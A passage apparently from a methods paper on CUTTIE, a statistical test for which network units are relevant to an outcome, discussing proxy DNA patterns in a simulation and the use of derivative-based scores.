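Proxies are a problem here too. In one simulation, the network relied on some DNA patterns that had no effect on the outcome but tended to occur with patterns that did. The network did not use the patterns that affected the outcome, so their units had no relevance scores and the test could not adjust for them. With 2,000 or more samples, CUTTIE selected the proxies. These selections were correct under its null hypothesis, because the proxies' relevance scores carried information about the outcome.

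CUTTIE accepts any score that is a fixed function of the network, so it could use the derivative of the output with respect to a unit. Because the test compares scores with outcomes, it could have power where conditional randomization with a fixed gradient has none. But its null hypothesis would be that the derivative carries no information about the outcome, not that the derivative is zero. If the output rose linearly with a unit's activation, the derivative would be the same for every sample, and CUTTIE would remove the unit before testing because its score is constant.
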